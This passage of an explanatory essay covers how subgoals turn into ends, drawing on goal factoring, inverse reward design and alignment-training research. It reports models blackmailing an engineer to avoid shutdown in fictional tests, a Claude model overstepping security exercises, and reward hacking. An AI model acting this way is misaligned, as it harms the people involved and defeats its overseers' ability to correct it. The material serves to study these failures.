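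A machine can have an experience gap only if it has experiences. A temporal-difference agent computes how far each reward falls short of its prediction, but it can do this without feeling disappointed. In their study of people, Dubey and colleagues used a number computed by their agents to represent happiness, which isn't evidence that the agents were unhappy. A language model can write movingly about the emptiness of success, but it learned to do so from people who have felt it, so its writing doesn't show that the model has.

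Bostrom points out that people file their tax returns for good reasons without feeling any drive to do so, and that a machine could pursue all its goals in that way. It might have nothing like the pull that "wanting" exerts on a rat or a smoker. If some machines do have experiences, researchers will need a way to detect them that doesn't rely on what the machines say, just as they filmed rats' faces to study "liking".

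This difference also affects how people discover mistakes. Nguyen's misery on the rock face helped him see that he had the wrong goal. An agent without experiences has no misery to warn it that its keys are useless, so it will keep collecting them until somebody notices that the chests are still shut and changes its training.

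## Attempts to keep objectives tied to their purpose

People can ask what an objective is for before they spend years on it, and designers can try to build machines that take an objective's purpose into account. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in experiments, while the evidence for others is mainly reports from people who found them useful.

### Goal factoring

The Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called goal factoring. A person picks something they do, lists everything it is for, and looks for other ways to get each item on the list. They then imagine living with the new plan, and keep the original activity if it still looks best.

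Valentine Smith, one of the Center's founders, used the method on marking his students' work, which took hours he needed for other things. He listed what marking did: it gave students feedback, motivated them, let him see how well he was teaching, and showed that he was competent and cared. He then imagined a button that would achieve all of this without any marking. He noticed that he would hesitate to press it, so he added to the list. After considering even random grades, he had students solve each test problem in black pen and then correct it in red while he projected the solution. By his account, this served every purpose and took him much less time.

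In the button test, a person imagines having the end without the means. The Center teaches that hesitation to press the button points to a purpose the person has not yet listed. Often it does, but a miser who had listed everything his money was for would also hesitate, because he wants the money itself. People may also be wrong about whether they would press the button.

The earner wants money for free time, which is worth 10 to her. A demanding job has a 0.6 chance of bringing free time and carries a burden of 5, so it seems to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1. A four-day week on lower pay has only a 0.5 chance of giving her as much free time, but its burden is 2, so the four-day week comes to 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

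She imagines the button and hesitates, because money would also protect her if she fell ill. That protection is worth 3 to her, which raises the demanding job to 4 and puts it ahead of the four-day week. But she can also get the protection from insurance, at a burden of 1. She should choose the four-day week with insurance, which is worth 5 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 5. If she had listed only free time, she would have picked the four-day week without insurance and left herself unprotected.

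Sometimes a person finds that they no longer want what an activity was for. *training regime day 7 goal factoring* compares this to opening a box in a cupboard and throwing away the contents. In other cases the goal is fine but the activity serves it badly, as when someone browses Reddit for hours a day to keep up with the news.

### What trials with people have found

The Center developed goal factoring by teaching and refining it, not from a particular body of psychological research, and reports that many former participants have found it useful. nwthomas, the writer who injured a knee meditating, reports a similar benefit from matching goals to values. Meditating for an hour or two a day used to take willpower, but three hours no longer did once the writer knew what the practice was for. The writer admits having no scientific evidence for the general claim.

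In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared 135 workshop participants' answers to the Center's survey shortly before the workshop with their answers about a year later. Neuroticism fell by 0.17 standard deviations, and the largest change was on a question the Center wrote itself, about whether emotions help or hinder people in pursuing their goals. This comparison cannot show what the workshop caused, since people may sign up when they are unusually dissatisfied and might have recovered anyway. It also covers the whole workshop, of which goal factoring is a small part.

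Psychologists have run controlled trials of related methods. In a 2002 study, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues had students set personal goals for a semester. They randomly assigned some of the students to a short training programme that encouraged them to make their goals their own and to remember the larger purposes behind them. On average, these students made no more progress than the rest. The programme seemed to be most helpful to students whose goals already suited them, who had the least need to revise those goals.

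Intervening before people commit to a goal may work better. *Rightly Crossing the Rubicon* (2019), by Sheldon, Mike Prentice and Evgeny Osin, reports that people chose more intrinsic goals, such as close relationships, if they first considered how well each possible goal suited them. But the study measured which goals people chose, not how they felt about them a year later, and participants may have guessed from the questions which goals the researchers approved of.

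The economist Steven Levitt tested a much blunter way to revise an objective. *Heads or Tails* (2021) describes a website where people who could not decide about a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a virtual coin. For important decisions, people assigned by the toss to make the change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier than people assigned to carry on. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that many of them had been holding on for too long. But the study covers only people who were already torn, which leaves out those who are content with a subgoal that has become an end, such as a miser who is happy hoarding money.

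None of these trials measured promotion. To do that, researchers would have to find people who had promoted a subgoal, teach half of them goal factoring, and see how many in each group gave up the subgoal.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A reward a designer writes for a machine is also a stand-in for a purpose. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted rather than as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to drive on dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward that produces this behaviour on her training map. The map contains no lava and she doesn't think of it, so the reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that follows the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest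 way.

With inverse reward design, the robot starts with a range of rewards that Alice might really have in mind. For each of these, it works out how likely she would have been to write the reward she did. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Suppose she can write either "avoid grass" or "seek grass". The resulting behaviour is worth 2 to her if it matches her real taste and 1 if it does not. With a β of 1, the chance that she writes "avoid grass" is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 if she dislikes grass, and 0.27 if she likes it. If the robot started with both tastes equally likely, it should be 73 per cent confident that she dislikes grass after reading "avoid grass". With a β of 3, it should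 be 95 per cent confident.

Lava is different because the training map has none. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same route, so Alice could just as easily have written either, whatever she thinks of lava. Her choice therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

The robot can be uncertain about the value of lava and still cross it. Suppose a shortcut across lava is worth 10 plus whatever the lava is worth to Alice, and a detour is worth 8. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −100 or +100, the shortcut is worth 10 on average, so a robot that maximises the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a set of plausible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut's worst case is −90 and the detour's is 8, so the robot takes the detour.

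They tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. It still entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the stated reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

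The method also helped prevent reward hacking. In one version, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but on the test map one sensor read some squares as grass and the other read them as the target. The literal robot could head for those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The robot also has to solve planning problems to interpret the reward, which takes a lot of computation in a complicated world. It can infer what Alice wants only if the possible rewards it considers include one close to her true reward.

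Asking the designer questions can reduce the need for caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer repeatedly choose between possible rewards, while the machine selects the questions it should learn most from. This performed much better on new maps than a single stated reward. But the machine can learn about lava this way only if the options include lava or a feature it shares with other terrain.

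Designers now often learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of examples. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes this method in its formal account of stand-in rewards and limits the length of each example. By the reasoning of inverse reward design, a person's preference between two short examples gives little evidence about consequences that appear only after both end, so an agent should be as cautious about those consequences as about lava.

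An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its stated reward is correct. The agent in the keys-and-chests game, for example, learned to pursue keys. Neither inverse reward design nor potential-based shaping addresses this problem, because both deal only with the reward that designers write.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Another approach is to train a model on the reasons for good conduct, hoping it will apply them in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with a strong goal and access to a company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down, and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. They often reasoned that they could not achieve their goal if they no longer existed, so staying in operation was a subgoal.

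The most obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with training on other data, using three tests: blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
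| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the model only talked it through with them. Although the model itself had to act in the tests, 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas much more like the tests.

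The difference was greater outside those tests. In a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct, whereas the model trained on advice did best in the overall misconduct category. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and the training also made the test less useful for detecting problems.

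Another experiment trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave and why. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and did not focus on blackmail. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefit of the documents persisted after later reinforcement learning aimed at avoiding harm.

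These results are strong, but they do not isolate the effect of giving reasons. To get the model to explain its reasons, the researchers gave it extra instructions, and in the best set they told it to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The examples may therefore have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. The advice data also depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training, so the quality of the answers seems to have mattered most.

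Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic. They found that training on similar dilemmas carried over badly, and showed only that some other kinds of training did better on the tests they ran.

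Kutasov and colleagues also report that Anthropic had used their methods on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. That presumably includes Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models involved when Claude broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. A model can evidently learn to refuse blackmail and still take an assigned exercise too far. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

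### What a subgoal loses when it becomes an end

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a reason to keep subgoals subordinate. They imagined a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa. The cook has to get some without smashing the eggs or wrecking the oven, because the cake needs those too. Once the cake is done, the cook no longer cares what happens to the oven. So the subgoal of getting cocoa comes with a restraint that the final goal lacks.

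In a restaurant the restraint extends further, because baking the cake is now a means of keeping the restaurant in business. The cook does not know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid using up ingredients or damaging tools. Other cooks share the kitchen, so it makes sense to put the eggs where the others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell speculate about building a machine that pursues every goal with this kind of restraint.

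The same reasoning shows what the earner loses if she starts to want money for its own sake. Suppose she needs both money and good health to enjoy her free time, and enjoying it is worth 10 to her. One job gives her a 0.9 chance of earning enough money but only a 0.5 chance of staying healthy. Another gives her chances of 0.6 and 0.9. If the two chances are independent, the first job is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 and the second 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4. While money is a means, she takes the second job. If money becomes the only thing she wants, she compares 0.9 with 0.6 and takes the first. She then cares about her health only as far as she needs it to earn.

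Few people want only one thing, though. If someone who has come to want money for its own sake also wants health for its own sake, her desire for health will restrain her pursuit of money. The argument therefore applies best to an agent with very few final goals, like the imaginary cook or a machine with a simple reward.

The restraint also protects only what the rest of the plan needs. The cook has a reason to spare the eggs, but no reason to spare a neighbour's fence unless breaking it would delay the cake. The models that blackmailed an engineer are an awkward case for the claim that subgoals are friendlier, because they treated staying in operation as a means to their goal, and nothing in that goal required them to leave the engineer alone. A cook who wanted the restaurant to keep its good name would have had more reason to be considerate. How friendly a subgoal is therefore depends on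 the goal above it. Wentworth and Lorell argue from examples and report no experiment.

### How often to check

A subgoal stays subordinate only if somebody occasionally checks whether it still serves its purpose, and checking takes time. Suppose the earner loses 2 units of value each time she does a proper review. Each week there is a 1 in 100 chance that her extra work stops serving its purpose, and after that she loses 4 units for every week she continues. Suppose she stops as soon as a review shows her the problem.

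| She reviews her plan | Cost of reviews per week | Expected waste per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2.00 | 0.02 | about 2.0 |
| Every 10 weeks | 0.20 | 0.19 | about 0.4 |
| Every 52 weeks | 0.04 | 0.88 | about 0.9 |

If *c* is the cost of a review, *p* the weekly chance that the link breaks and *L* the weekly loss afterwards, the best interval between reviews is roughly the square root of 2*c* ÷ (*pL*), or 10 weeks in this case. She should review more often if reviews cost less, if her circumstances are changing quickly or if she would lose more each week after the link breaks. Constant checking is the worst of the three options, and it has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Someone who keeps asking what her music is for will find it hard to become absorbed in it, and an official who reconsiders a rule in every case no longer provides the reliability that the rule was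 meant to ensure.

A review can also fail. Deliberating about a strategy did not reduce surrogation, for example. And someone who has come to value money for its own sake may carefully review her plan and still approve it every time, because she now judges it by how much it earns.

Researchers have often relied on reading an AI model's written reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. Lindsey warns that this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

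A person can make checking easier by deciding in advance what would count as enough. The limit on chocolates in Hsee's experiment spared participants from asking themselves whether they wanted more. While the earner still wants money only for free time, she could write down the sum at which she will ask for a shorter week. She can raise the figure later, but if she can't name a new use for the extra money, that is some evidence that she has come to want money for its own sake.
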